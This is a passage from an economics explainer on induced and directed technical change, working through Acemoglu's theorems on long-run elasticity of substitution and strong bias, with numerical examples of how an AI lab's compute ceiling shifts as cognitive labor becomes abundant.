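Adding the direct effect of abundance to the induced bias gives the full change in labor's relative marginal product for each 1% rise in L/K:

−1/σ + (σ − 1)²/[σ(1 + σδ)] = (σ − 2 − δ)/(1 + σδ)

This expression is part of Acemoglu's theorem. The long-run elasticity of substitution is minus one divided by it, so simple algebra gives

σ_LR = (1 + σδ)/(2 + δ − σ)

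where σ is the short-run elasticity. The formula applies as long as σ is below 2 + δ. Two further lines of algebra show how the long-run elasticity compares with the short-run one and with one:

σ_LR − σ = (1 − σ)²/(2 + δ − σ)

σ_LR − 1 = (σ − 1)(1 + δ)/(2 + δ − σ)

The table gives the long-run elasticity for several short-run values and two values of δ.

| Short-run σ | Long-run σ, δ = 0 | Long-run σ, δ = 1 |
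|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 1.67 |

(The theorem requires strictly convex costs, so the δ = 0 column is best read as a limit that the long-run elasticity approaches as δ becomes small.)

Under the theorem's assumptions, the long-run elasticity is never lower than the short-run one, because the gap between them is a square divided by a positive number. A lab's σ therefore cannot fall from 0.5 to 0.4 as technology adjusts, a possibility that the LeChatelier principle alone does not rule out. Such a fall could still happen if technology does something other than multiply the two inputs.

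The gap disappears at σ = 1, because augmenting one input then favors neither of them. The developer also has no reason to change the direction of technology, since the total value of labor relative to compute stays the same however abundant labor becomes.

When the short-run elasticity σ is near one, the boundary between complements and substitutes, this kind of adjustment raises it very little, because the increase depends on the square of σ's distance from one. With δ = 1, a short-run σ of 0.9 becomes about 0.905 in the long run. Among complements, the elasticity rises most for inputs that are hardest to substitute at first.

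### Why complements remain complements

In the formula, σ_LR − 1 has the same sign as σ − 1 whenever δ is above −1 and the long-run demand curve slopes down. Under these conditions, if labor and compute are gross complements in the short run, they are also gross complements in the long run.

To see why, suppose that labor and compute are gross complements in the short run but that the long-run σ is above one. More labor would then raise labor's total value relative to compute's, and developers would raise A_L relative to A_K, since their effort follows total value. But when the short-run σ is below one, the extra labor alone lowers labor's relative marginal product by more than enough to reduce its relative total value, and raising A_L/A_K lowers that marginal product further. Labor's relative total value would therefore fall, which contradicts the assumption that the long-run σ is above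 one.

Hicks listed three ways an economy can substitute an abundant input for a scarce one: people can buy more of the goods that use a lot of the abundant input, firms can adopt known methods that were previously unprofitable, and inventors can look for new methods. He observed that an induced invention that is profitable only at the new prices raises the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is an early statement of the idea that σ is higher in the long run. He thought that without invention, σ would eventually fall below one as capital accumulated and its best uses ran out. If invention was active, he thought capital growth would very likely raise capital's share of income relative to labor's, which requires σ to be above one.

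Acemoglu's theorem supports the first part of this view, that induced invention raises the elasticity. It doesn't support the hope that invention can raise it from below one to above one, at least if inventors can only augment the two inputs and the cost of doing so rises as the theorem assumes. Hicks didn't limit inventors in these ways, so the theorem doesn't refute him either.

The theorem uses the local values of σ and δ, meaning their values at the current mix of inputs and technology, and σ may vary over a large change in labor. If σ stays below one throughout the change, the total value of labor keeps falling relative to that of compute, even if labor grows a thousandfold. If σ rises above one at some point, the direction of innovation changes there.

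### What happens to the compute ceiling

A numerical example shows how this kind of adjustment affects a lab with a fixed stock of compute. The example uses the CES function with equal weights, a short-run σ of 0.5, and Acemoglu's cost function with δ = 1. K is fixed at one, and the cost constants are chosen so that A_L, A_K and output all equal one when L is one. Output is the lab's research speed, and the lab gives up some of that speed to get better methods. Solving the developer's problem for larger amounts of labor gives the following results.

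| Labor | A_K | A_L | Speed, technology fixed | Speed, technology adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

With ten times the labor, the lab improves both multipliers, because a lab with more resources gains more from better methods, but it improves A_K much more. Labor's marginal product relative to compute's falls to about 1/46 of its starting level, instead of the 1/100 it would reach with technology fixed. The total value of labor relative to compute still falls, because the long-run σ of 0.6 is below 1, but it falls to 22% of its starting level instead of 10%.

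With a thousand times the labor, the lab lets A_L drop below its starting level because it has so much labor that making each unit more effective is no longer worthwhile.

Compute still limits output, but the ceiling rises from 2 to 8. With unlimited labor, output is twice A_K, and A_K stops at 4 because further improvement would cost more than it added. The speeds in the table don't subtract the cost of technology, which is half of each figure in the last column. Net of that cost, the ceiling rises from 1.5 to 4.

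A lab can't find its new ceiling by putting the long-run σ into the ordinary CES formula. With σ = 0.6 and equal weights, that formula gives a ceiling of 2.8, but it leaves out the general improvement in technology that lets the same chips do more. The long-run σ describes how labor and compute trade off as technology changes, whereas the ceiling also depends on how much the lab can improve A_K. In this example δ governs both, but the theorem allows the cost of improving the two technologies together to rise at a different rate from the relative cost of improving one of them. Two labs with the same long-run σ could therefore have very different ceilings.

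## Strong equilibrium bias: when an input's price rises with its supply

In the examples so far, technology only softens the fall in labor's relative marginal product as labor becomes abundant. A strong enough shift in technology toward labor can reverse the fall, making labor more valuable than when it was scarce. Acemoglu calls this strong equilibrium bias. An input's price here is its marginal product, which is what competing employers pay for it. The bias is relative if the abundant input's price rises compared with the other input's price, and absolute if the abundant input's own price rises.

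### When the relative price rises

By the earlier formula, a 1% rise in L/K changes labor's relative marginal product by (σ − 2 − δ)/(1 + σδ) percent once technology has adjusted. As long as the denominator is positive, the change is a rise when

σ > 2 + δ

If δ = 1 and σ = 4, a 10% rise in labor relative to compute at first lowers labor's relative marginal product by only 2.5%, so labor's total value grows by about 7.5% relative to compute's. Developers respond by raising A_L/A_K by 6%, which adds 4.5% to labor's relative marginal product and leaves it 2% above its starting level.

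A high σ helps because labor loses little value as it becomes abundant, and because improvements in A_L raise labor's relative marginal product almost proportionally. A low δ helps because developers can push one technology far ahead of the other at little extra cost.

When δ is above −1, the threshold is above one, so strong relative bias can occur only between inputs that are already gross substitutes, where there is no compute ceiling to remove. If cognitive labor and research compute are gross complements, this kind of technology then cannot make labor's relative price rise with its supply.

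As σ rises toward the threshold, the long-run elasticity of substitution grows without bound, and above the threshold it is negative, because the denominator of its formula, 2 + δ − σ, passes through zero. The table shows this for δ = 1. The middle columns give the percentage change in labor's relative marginal product for each 1% rise in L/K.

| Short-run σ | Change, technology fixed | Change, technology adjusted | Long-run σ |
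|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.33 | 3 |
| 2.5 | −0.40 | −0.14 | 7 |
| 2.9 | −0.34 | −0.03 | 39 |
| 3 | −0.33 | 0 | infinite |
| 3.1 | −0.32 | +0.02 | −41 |
| 4 | −0.25 | +0.20 | −5 |
| 10 | −0.10 | +0.64 | −1.6 |

At σ = 3, labor's relative price no longer depends on how much labor there is, as if the inputs were perfect substitutes. Just above σ = 3, the long-run elasticity is a very large negative number, and it moves toward zero as the bias gets stronger. An elasticity of −1.6 therefore means a stronger bias than −41 does, and it makes little sense to ask whether −5 is "higher" than 4. The change in relative price is easier to interpret because it rises smoothly through zero. On both sides of the threshold, it is never lower in the long run than in the short run.

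### The skill premium as a worked case

Acemoglu's best-known numbers for strong bias date from 2002 and concern the skill premium, the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers' wages. He took a short-run σ between 1.4 and 2 and assumed state dependence, meaning that inventors build on earlier inventions of the same kind, so past work on one group's technology makes further work on it cheaper. State dependence, written s, enters the formulas as a negative cost curvature, s = −δ. With s = 0.2, the threshold for strong bias drops from 2 to 1.8, which is within his range for σ.

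| | σ = 1.4 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in skill premium per 1% more skilled workers, technology fixed | −0.71 | −0.50 |
| The same, technology adjusted | −0.56 | +0.33 |
| Long-run σ | 1.8 | −3 |

Suppose the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers doubles. In the long run, the skill premium falls by about a third if σ = 1.4 and rises by about a quarter if σ = 2. A growing supply of skilled workers could therefore raise their relative wage at plausible values of σ, but the result depends on where σ lies in that range and on the assumed state dependence.

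In the 2005 working paper, Acemoglu suggests that induced bias may explain why recent technology has favored skilled workers, whose numbers had grown, and why nineteenth-century technology favored unskilled workers, whose numbers were growing in British cities. Weak bias is enough for both explanations, since they concern only the direction of technology. Attributing an actual rise in the skill premium to the growing supply of skilled workers alone would require strong bias.

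### Why technology raises the abundant input's own price

The results on relative bias depend on technology that multiplies the two inputs. With other kinds of technology, an abundant input can become more productive while the scarce input's productivity rises even more. Acemoglu found a much more general result for absolute bias, which concerns only the input's own marginal product.

The theorem on weak absolute bias states that a small increase in an input induces technology that raises, or at least does not lower, that input's marginal product at given amounts of the inputs. Acemoglu (2007), in *General Theory of Directed Technical Change*, a set of lecture slides, sketches the proof for a single technology variable θ. Let F(L, θ) be output minus the cost of technology, with compute fixed. The developer chooses θ so that F_θ = 0, and at a proper maximum F_θθ is negative. When labor rises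 slightly, the best θ changes at the rate

dθ/dL = −F_Lθ/F_θθ

Labor's marginal product is F_L, and F_Lθ is the rate at which it changes as θ rises. The new technology therefore changes labor's marginal product at the rate

F_Lθ × dθ/dL = −F_Lθ²/F_θθ

This cannot be negative, because F_θθ is negative and the cross term is squared, as in the LeChatelier principle. When there are more workers, the developer has a reason to expand a technology that makes them more productive and cut back one that makes them less productive.

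The proof extends to any number of technology variables. Their combined effect favors labor even if some individual changes do not. The proof requires the best technology to change smoothly, but it doesn't require a CES function or constant returns to scale. If a small increase in labor makes the developer switch to a very different technology, the derivatives in the proof do not exist.

### Large changes and the meaning of bias

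As with the LeChatelier principle, a result for small changes may fail for large ones. Acemoglu's counterexample has the net production function

F(L, θ) = L + (L − L²/8)θ − C(θ)

A higher θ raises labor's marginal product when L is below 4 and lowers it when L is above 4. If the cost C(θ) is θ²/2, the best θ is L − L²/8. When labor increases from 1 to 5, the best θ rises from 0.875 to 1.875. At L = 5, labor's marginal product is 1 − θ/4, so this increase in θ lowers it from 0.78 to 0.53.

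The local theorem still holds at every step. As labor grows from 1 to 4, θ rises to 2, and each increase favors labor at the amount then in use. As labor grows from 4 to 5, θ falls slightly, which also favors labor. But θ still ends higher than it started, which is bad for labor at L = 5. Acemoglu calls this a "reversal in the meaning of bias."

To rule out such reversals, the global theorem assumes that any increase in θ raises labor's marginal product at every amount of labor in the range. If technology has several parts, improving one must never reduce the gain from improving another. These conditions resemble the ones Milgrom and Roberts used for the LeChatelier principle. Under them, the theorem covers changes of any size and technologies that come in separate versions, and the new technology favors labor at every amount of labor in the range.

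Checking only the starting and ending amounts of labor would not be enough. In the counterexample, a higher θ adds more to output at L = 5 than at L = 1, which makes labor and θ look like complements, but the reversal occurs between those two amounts.

### When the input's own price rises

Weak absolute bias compares the old and new technologies at the same amount of labor. To find whether the wage rises overall, we have to add the direct effect of having more labor:

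dw/dL = F_LL − F_Lθ²/F_θθ

Here w is the wage. The direct effect F_LL is negative or zero, because labor has diminishing returns at a given technology, while the induced effect is positive or zero. The wage rises with the supply of labor exactly when

F_Lθ² > F_LL F_θθ

This inequality means that F is not jointly concave in labor and technology at that point. A jointly concave function never curves upward, whichever way the two variables move. F may curve downward when either labor or technology changes alone, yet curve upward when they rise together. Acemoglu's theorem on strong absolute bias establishes the same condition for any number of technology variables, provided the best technology changes smoothly and is not at the limit of what is possible.

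The condition also connects to the LeChatelier principle, where q measured the size of each round of adjustment relative to the one before and was below one at a proper maximum. With the same q, the wage changes with the supply of labor at the rate F_LL(1 − q). Strong absolute bias therefore occurs when q exceeds one. A firm free to hire at a fixed wage would then keep expanding in ever larger rounds. But when the economy's supply of labor is fixed, firms cannot all expand, and their competition for workers raises the wage instead.

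One of Acemoglu's examples uses the function

F(L, θ) = 4√L + Lθ − θ²/2

The best θ equals L, and the wage is 2/√L + θ. At L = 1, θ is 1 and the wage is 3. If labor increases to 4 while θ stays at 1, the wage falls to 2, but it rises to 5 once the developer raises θ to 4. Here q equals L^(3/2), so the long-run demand curve slopes down when L is below 1 and up when L is above 1. The wage falls from 4.25 at L = 0.25 to 3 at L = 1, for example.

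Strong bias holds for large increases in labor without the extra conditions of the global theorem on weak bias. If the wage rises with each small increase in labor along the way, it must be higher at the end. The small steps can be added up because each one includes the whole change in the wage.

### The equilibrium as a saddle point

Suppose the economy in this example has 4 units of labor, so θ is 4 and the wage is 5. Firms choose how much labor to hire, taking θ and the wage as given, while a separate developer chooses θ, taking the amount of labor as given. The table shows how net output minus the wage bill, F − 5L, changes if labor or technology moves away from equilibrium.

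| Labor | θ | Change in F − 5L |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | +0.44 |
| 3 | 3 | +0.43 |

Hiring more labor alone would reduce profit, and so would improving technology alone, so neither the firms nor the developer has a reason to change course. But if labor and θ both rose by one, or both fell by one, the total would increase. The equilibrium is therefore a saddle point, like a mountain pass from which the ground falls in some directions and rises in others.

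When the supply of labor grows, the developer raises θ. Output rises as labor and θ increase together, and each further unit of labor adds more to it than the last, so firms bid more for labor.

### Who chooses the technology

Acemoglu compares economies that differ in who makes the technology decision.

| Economy | Who chooses technology | Who chooses how much labor to hire | Can the wage rise with labor supply? |
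|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized (D) | Each firm, for itself | The same firm | No |
| Centralized (C) | A public research body | Firms | Yes |
| Monopoly (M) | An inventor who sells machines | Firms | Yes |

In the decentralized economy, technology is like another input that the firm buys. If F were the function in the example, a firm paying a wage of 5 would not stop at L = 4 and θ = 4. It could raise its profit by increasing both, and would want to keep expanding without limit. Every other firm would too, so no competitive equilibrium could exist. Acemoglu therefore assumes in this economy that F is jointly concave or has constant returns to scale in inputs and technology together, which rules out strong bias.

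The other economies need concavity only in the inputs. The research body and the monopolist solve the same technology problem, and both take the economy's supply of labor as given, so neither can hire more labor to go with a better technology.

A short argument shows why a single decision-maker who chooses both things can't have an upward-sloping demand for labor. Suppose a firm picks labor L₁ and technology θ₁ at wage w₁, and L₂ and θ₂ at wage w₂. At each wage, its choice must be at least as profitable as the other one:

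F(L₁, θ₁) − w₁L₁ ≥ F(L₂, θ₂) − w₁L₂

F(L₂, θ₂) − w₂L₂ ≥ F(L₁, θ₁) − w₂L₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels output and leaves

(w₁ − w₂)(L₁ − L₂) ≤ 0

So the firm never hires more labor at a higher wage. The argument does not require concavity, and it holds for large changes and for technologies that come in separate versions. It applies equally to an AI lab that buys cognitive labor at a market price and develops its own methods.

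When different agents choose labor and θ, the argument fails because nobody makes these comparisons. In the example, a firm that controlled both labor and θ and faced a wage of 3 would prefer 4 units of labor with θ = 4 to 1 unit with θ = 1. But firms in the example take θ as given and choose only labor. Each firm's demand curve slopes down at any given θ. When the labor supply grows, θ rises and shifts all these curves up, so the economy's upward-sloping curve joins points on different short-run curves.

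The 2005 working paper contains an apparent exception. Firms in the decentralized economy choose between two technologies, θ = 1 and θ = 4, where output is √(Lθ) and technology costs θ. In Acemoglu's account, when labor rises from 4 to just over 9 units per firm, all firms switch to θ = 4 and the wage rises from 1/4 to about 1/3. The lecture slides also state that strong bias is possible in this economy if the set of technologies is finite.

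But the example is not an equilibrium. At a wage of 1/3, a firm with θ = 4 does best with 9 units of labor and loses 1, while a firm with θ = 1 does best with 2.25 units and loses only 0.25. (These figures leave out the firm's income from other inputs, which is the same either way.) Firms would therefore switch back to θ = 1. At a wage of 1/4, they earn the same with θ = 1 and 4 units of labor as with θ = 4 and 16 units. If there are 9 units per firm, seven twelfths of the firms can choose θ = 1 and five twelfths θ = 4, and the wage stays at 1/4. The demand curve is therefore flat between 4 and 16 units per firm, not upward-sloping.

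### How common strong bias might be

Acemoglu argues that strong bias is not rare, because when different parties choose inputs and technology, their choices need not be a joint maximum. Strong bias requires some increasing returns to inputs and technology together, but these arise naturally when many workers can use the same invention. He also proves that for any strictly convex cost of a single technology variable, some production functions have strong bias, and that sufficiently small changes to such a function preserve it. Fewer production functions have strong bias when the cost is more convex at the equilibrium technology.

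This shows that strong bias doesn't depend on an exact coincidence, but not how often real economies meet the condition. Functions that meet it can still do so after small changes and yet be a tiny share of all possible functions. The working paper calls empirical testing the most important task for future research.

### The shape of the isoquants

Joint concavity determines whether an input's own price rises with its supply. Jonas Löbbing (also spelled Loebbing) gives the corresponding condition for relative prices in his doctoral thesis, *Essays on Economic Inequality* (2020). It concerns the production function that results once technology has fully adjusted to each combination of inputs. Some increase in an input's relative supply raises its relative price if and only if this function is not quasiconcave. Every such increase raises the relative price or leaves it unchanged if and only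 if the function is quasiconvex. The theorem assumes that relative prices depend on the ratio of the inputs and not on the scale of production, but it does not require technology to multiply the inputs.

Quasiconcavity and quasiconvexity describe the shape of isoquants, the curves that join all combinations of inputs giving the same output. The slope of an isoquant equals the relative marginal product of the two inputs. With a quasiconcave function, isoquants bow toward the origin, and labor's relative marginal product falls as a lab moves toward more labor and less compute. With a quasiconvex function, isoquants bow outward, and labor's relative marginal product rises. Scale doesn't affect relative prices, so comparing points on one isoquant covers every change in the input ratio.

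Suppose output is A_L·L + A_K·K, so the inputs are perfect substitutes at any given technology, and that technology costs (A_L² + A_K²)/2. The developer sets A_L equal to L and A_K equal to K. Net output is then (L² + K²)/2, and its isoquants are quarter circles, which bow outward. Ten units of labor alone, or ten of compute alone, yield 50, while five of each yield only 25, because with a single input the developer can concentrate on a single technology. Labor's relative marginal product is L/K, so doubling the relative supply of labor doubles its relative price.

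Löbbing concludes that strong relative bias requires some innovation, and that independent firms adopting existing technologies is not enough. Innovation can produce strong bias through spillovers between firms or through inventors who sell the same idea to many firms. In his model of automation, a larger relative supply of skilled workers leads firms to give more tasks to machines. If the machines' productivity is fixed, low-skilled workers still gain overall. If firms can also invest in better machines, low-skilled wages may fall, both relative to skilled wages and in absolute terms.

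Increasing returns to scale can make an input's own price rise with its supply, even without outward-bowed isoquants. One example is the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1) with equal weights, the cost function from Acemoglu's main example, and δ = 0.5. If labor quadruples while compute stays fixed, both multipliers quadruple and output rises eightfold. Labor's marginal product doubles, which is strong absolute bias. But compute's marginal product rises eightfold, so labor's relative price falls to a quarter of its original level, as it would with technology fixed. The long-run elasticity of substitution is still one. So even if an extra researcher becomes more valuable as the number of researchers grows, labor and compute need not be gross substitutes.

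## How the cost of innovation sets the size of the gap

Two labs with the same short-run σ can have very different long-run elasticities. Suppose both have a short-run σ of 0.5 and cognitive labor becomes abundant in each. In the first lab, each improvement in the use of compute is harder to find than the last, while in the second, each improvement makes the next one easier to find. The second lab can improve its compute technology much further, so its long-run σ is higher. The cost curvature δ represents this difference in the formula for the long-run elasticity, and it can be negative when research builds on earlier research.

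### Research that builds on past research

In Acemoglu's 2002 model, scientists choose which of two technologies to work on. If the inputs are cognitive labor and compute, the rate at which one scientist improves the labor technology is proportional to

A_L^((1+s)/2) × A_K^((1−s)/2)

The exponents are swapped for the compute technology. The number s is the degree of state dependence. When s is 0, past work on either technology helps equally with both. When s is 1, only past work on the same technology helps. Dividing the labor rate by the compute rate gives a scientist's productivity in labor technology relative to compute technology, which is (A_L/A_K)^s.

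Scientists also care about what an invention earns. Acemoglu (2003), in *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change*, explains that if n inventions already make use of labor, each one gets only 1/n of the workers, so its profit is proportional to the total value of labor divided by n. A technology that is far ahead therefore offers less for each further invention. In the long run both technologies must attract scientists, so the two kinds of work must pay equally well, which requires

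(L/K) × (MP_L/MP_K) = constant × (A_L/A_K)^(1−s)

This is the developer's condition from the theorem on weak bias, with 1 − s in place of 1 + δ. The long-run elasticity is therefore the earlier formula with s = −δ:

σ_LR = (1 − sσ)/(2 − s − σ)

Without state dependence, the long-run elasticity reduces to 1/(2 − σ). With full state dependence (s = 1), its numerator and denominator are both 1 − σ, so it equals one for any short-run σ. The table shows the results for intermediate values of s.

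| Short-run σ | Long-run σ, s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1 |

Moderate state dependence has little effect on the long-run σ. Going from s = 0 to s = 0.5 raises it by only 0.08 in the second row, and most of the increase toward one happens as s approaches one. At s = 0.9, the long-run σ barely depends on the short-run σ.

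The formula only makes sense if the economy returns to its long-run technology after a disturbance. Suppose chance pushes A_L/A_K 1% above its long-run level while the supplies of labor and compute stay the same. Scientists become s% more productive in labor technology relative to compute technology, but each labor-augmenting invention earns 1/σ percent less relative to a compute-augmenting one. If s is smaller than 1/σ, the fall in earnings is the larger effect, and scientists move back toward compute technology. If s is larger, they pile into labor technology, its lead grows, and research ends up entirely on one side. Stability therefore requires

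σ < 1/s

Gross complements always meet this condition when s is at most one, but gross substitutes may not. With s = 0.5, for example, the long-run formula applies only when σ is below 2.

### Kennedy's constant shares

Under full state dependence, innovation tends to keep the shares of income going to labor and capital constant. Kennedy made this claim in 1964 with his innovation possibilities frontier. In a 2003 article, Acemoglu derived the same result by assuming that firms invent for profit.

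An invention that uses labor earns an amount proportional to the total value of labor divided by n, the number of such inventions. But with full state dependence, a scientist's output of new inventions is proportional to n. The two effects cancel, so the return to labor-augmenting research depends only on the total value of labor. The return to capital-augmenting research likewise depends only on the total value of capital, so both kinds of research are worthwhile only at one particular division of income between labor and capital.

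If capital's share rises above that level, scientists switch to capital-augmenting inventions. When labor and capital are gross complements, these inventions make capital less scarce relative to labor and bring its share back down. If they were gross substitutes, the inventions would raise capital's share further, so the equilibrium under full state dependence is stable only when the short-run σ is below one.

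Acemoglu wanted to explain why labor's share of income in the United States and France had shown no trend over 80 years, despite large swings lasting a decade or two. In his model, the share can move while technology adjusts, but it then returns to its old level. The data can't confirm that full state dependence is the cause, because any model with a short-run σ below one and a long-run σ of one would fit them about as well.

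In his model, capital accumulates but labor does not, so in the long run all technical progress augments labor. An AI lab with a fixed stock of chips and a growing supply of cognitive labor faces the reverse situation, so by the same logic all of its long-run progress would augment compute.

For the total value of labor relative to compute to stay constant, A_K/A_L must rise in the same proportion as L/K. A lab with a thousand times its present labor would therefore need to improve its compute technology a thousandfold relative to its labor technology. If A_K/A_L grew by 50% a year, this would take 17 years.

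The strength of state dependence in practice is uncertain. Acemoglu points to empirical work that finds substantial spillovers from past research, but s depends on whether those spillovers stay within one kind of technology. A better method for training small test models might help researchers find the next such method, and it might help them build better research assistants just as much. If it does both, s is low, even though research builds heavily on earlier work.

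### When supplies respond to prices

So far, we have taken the supplies of labor and compute as given and let technology respond to them. Li and Bental (2023), in *What determines the Direction of Technological Progress?*, object that supplies respond too. When an input becomes expensive, people look for ways to use less of it, but they also produce more of it. An earlier version of their paper gives oil as an example. The price shock of 1973 led carmakers to double the fuel economy of American cars between 1975 and 1985. It also prompted a search for new sources such as shale, and when the additional oil brought prices down, the incentive to save fuel weakened.

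Li and Bental keep the rest of Acemoglu's 2003 model, including full state dependence, but let households invest in both inputs with diminishing returns. Let ε_L and ε_K be the supply elasticities of the two inputs, the percentage by which supply rises when the input's price rises by 1%. On a path of steady growth,

(growth rate of A_K)/(growth rate of A_L) = (1 + ε_L)/(1 + ε_K)

If ε_L is 4 and ε_K is 1, compute-augmenting progress is 2.5 times as fast as labor-augmenting progress. The short-run σ does not appear in the formula. With full state dependence, effective compute A_K·K and effective labor A_L·L must grow at the same rate, so the technology that augments the slower-growing input must improve faster.

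Li and Bental apply this to economic history. Before the industrial revolution, population grew readily when incomes rose, so technical progress did little for the productivity of labor. Later, the supply of labor became harder to expand and the supply of machines became easier to expand, and progress shifted toward making labor more productive.

This limits what the elasticity formula can predict, but it doesn't make the formula wrong. The 2023 version separates the direction of technical change, which is the ratio of the two growth rates, from its bias, which is the effect of technology on relative marginal products. The long-run σ describes how relative marginal products depend on relative quantities once technology has adjusted, but it doesn't predict the quantities themselves. If chips became expensive enough for manufacturers to build many more of them, the lab would end up at a different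 point on the same long-run curve.

The result about supply elasticities also relies on full state dependence. In the earlier version, growth under partial state dependence is steady only when both inputs have the same supply elasticity, and the two technologies then improve at the same rate. The disagreement has little practical effect for a lab whose labor and compute are gross complements. If cognitive labor is easy to expand and chips are not, research concentrates on compute under both theories.

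### A fixed menu of methods

Growth models make it hard to see what happens to the compute ceiling, because both multipliers keep rising and the ceiling rises with them. It is easier to see if the lab chooses from a fixed set of methods. Suppose that it can have any combination of multipliers satisfying

A_K^ω + A_L^ω = 2

Today's methods, with both multipliers at one, are on this menu. To get more out of each unit of compute, the lab must accept less from each unit of labor. It might adopt experimental designs that need far fewer runs but weeks of analysis before each one. The exponent ω determines how much compute productivity the lab can gain for the labor productivity it gives up. For any positive ω, a lab that gave up labor productivity altogether could raise A_K from 1 to a limit of 2^(1/ω). That limit is 1.4 when ω = 2, where the menu is a quarter circle. It rises to 2 when ω = 1 and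 to 16 when ω = 0.25.

We can work out the long-run production function directly. Take the CES function with equal weights, and write u for A_K^ω and v for A_L^ω, so that u + v = 2. Then

Y^ρ = ½K^ρ u^(ρ/ω) + ½L^ρ v^(ρ/ω)

At the best method, moving slightly along the menu makes no difference to output. A small increase in u, matched by an equal decrease in v, must therefore have no effect on the right side:

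K^ρ u^(ρ/ω − 1) = L^ρ v^(ρ/ω − 1)

Solving for u/v gives

u/v = (K/L)^(ρ_LR), where 1/ρ_LR = 1/ρ − 1/ω

Since u and v add up to 2, this determines both of them. Putting them back into the production function and collecting the exponents leaves

Y = [½K^(ρ_LR) + ½L^(ρ_LR)]^(1/ρ_LR)

The result is another CES function with a different parameter. It is the envelope of the short-run functions, meaning that it gives the output of the best method for each mix of labor and compute.

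Along the menu, the lab must give up (A_L/A_K)^(ω−1) units of A_K per unit of A_L gained, for small changes. So ω − 1 corresponds to the cost curvature δ, and 1 − ω corresponds to the state dependence s. Substituting δ = ω − 1 into the earlier formula for σ_LR gives the same long-run elasticity as the envelope does.

León-Ledesma and Satchi (2019) published an equivalent result in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, where firms choose capital, labor and a point on a technology frontier. They prove that a short-run CES function becomes a long-run CES function with a higher elasticity only if the frontier has this form, with suitable weights on the two terms. They also derive σ_LR for any smooth frontier from its curvature at the chosen point. Their formula is the same as the one here when curvature is measured by −ω.

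### What the menu does to the ceiling

When labor becomes unlimited, the lab raises A_K as far as the menu allows, so the compute ceiling rises by a factor of 2^(1/ω). The table uses a short-run ρ of −0.4, which puts the ceiling with fixed methods at 5.7 times today's speed.

| Menu | Long-run σ | Highest A_K | Speed with 10 times the labor | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | Compute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
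| Methods fixed | 0.71 | 1 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| ω = 1 | 0.78 | 2 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| ω = 0.5 | 0.82 | 4 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 23 |
| ω = 0.25 | 0.87 | 16 | 2.9 | 13 | 91 |
| ω = 0.1 | 0.93 | 1,024 | 3.0 | 20 | 5,793 |
| ω near 0 | 1 | no limit | 3.2 | 32 | none |

The menu affects the ceiling far more than it affects the speeds. At ω = 0.25 the ceiling is 16 times as high as with fixed methods, but a lab with a thousand times today's labor would be less than three times as fast as it would be with fixed methods. Reaching half the ceiling takes 17 times today's labor with fixed methods and about 1.5 million times at ω = 0.25. So a large rise in the ceiling may have little effect on research at the amounts of labor a lab could obtain.

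These figures are for equal weights on compute and labor. If compute has weight α, and today's methods are the best choice for today's inputs, the ceiling rises by a factor of (1/α)^(1/ω). At ω = 1, the factor is 3.3 for a weight of 0.3 and 1.4 for a weight of 0.7. Labs where compute has a lower weight start with a higher ceiling and also gain more from adjusting their methods.

When the menu is fixed, the ordinary CES formula gives the right ceiling if you use the long-run σ, which was not true in the earlier example, where the lab could also spend more on technology in general.

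### Where a menu's shape might come from

The exponent ω has so far been arbitrary. Several economists have offered reasons for particular values, mostly with national economies in mind.

Jones (2005), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, derived a menu from how people discover ideas. Each idea in his model is a method of production with its own multipliers, A_K and A_L. Within a method, labor and capital substitute poorly or not at all, but a firm can switch to whichever known method best suits its mix of inputs. Jones assumed that A_K and A_L are independent draws from Pareto distributions, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x.

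Suppose the chance that an idea's A_K exceeds x is x^(−κ) and the chance that its A_L exceeds y is, independently, y^(−κ). Of N ideas, about N·x^(−κ)·y^(−κ) then exceed both levels. The edge of the menu lies roughly where that number is one, so the product of x and y is constant along it. This corresponds to the limit as ω goes to zero, where the menu A_K^ω + A_L^ω = 2 becomes A_K·A_L = 1. Jones accordingly found that the long-run production function is Cobb-Douglas, with an elasticity of one, however low the elasticity within each method.

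Samuel Kortum showed that models of searching for ideas need Pareto distributions if growth is to continue at a steady rate. This is a good reason to use them in a model of two centuries of economic growth, but a much weaker reason to think that one lab's methods for saving compute have a Pareto tail, because progress in a single narrow activity may not be steady.

The ceiling remains in the long run if the tails are thinner. León-Ledesma and Satchi report that Jakub Growiec later derived a long-run CES function from Weibull distributions, where the chance of exceeding x is exp(−x^k). Counting ideas as before gives x^k + y^k = ln N, so ω equals k, which is always positive. At k = 1, the chance of a larger gain falls exponentially, and long-run adjustment doubles the ceiling but doesn't remove it.

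Growiec (2006) concluded that Jones's result also depends on the two draws being independent. He let them depend on each other and derived a family of production functions that includes both the Cobb-Douglas and the CES. The journal version, *A new class of production functions and an argument against purely labor-augmenting technical change*, adds that even very slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn that result.

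Growiec connected the draws with a formula called a Clayton copula. If we apply it to the chances of exceeding x and y and count ideas again, the edge of the menu is x^ω + y^ω = constant. The exponent ω is positive when ideas that are good for one input tend to be good for the other, and negative when ideas that are very good for one input tend to be bad for the other. When ω is positive, balanced methods are nearly the best available, and specializing gains little.

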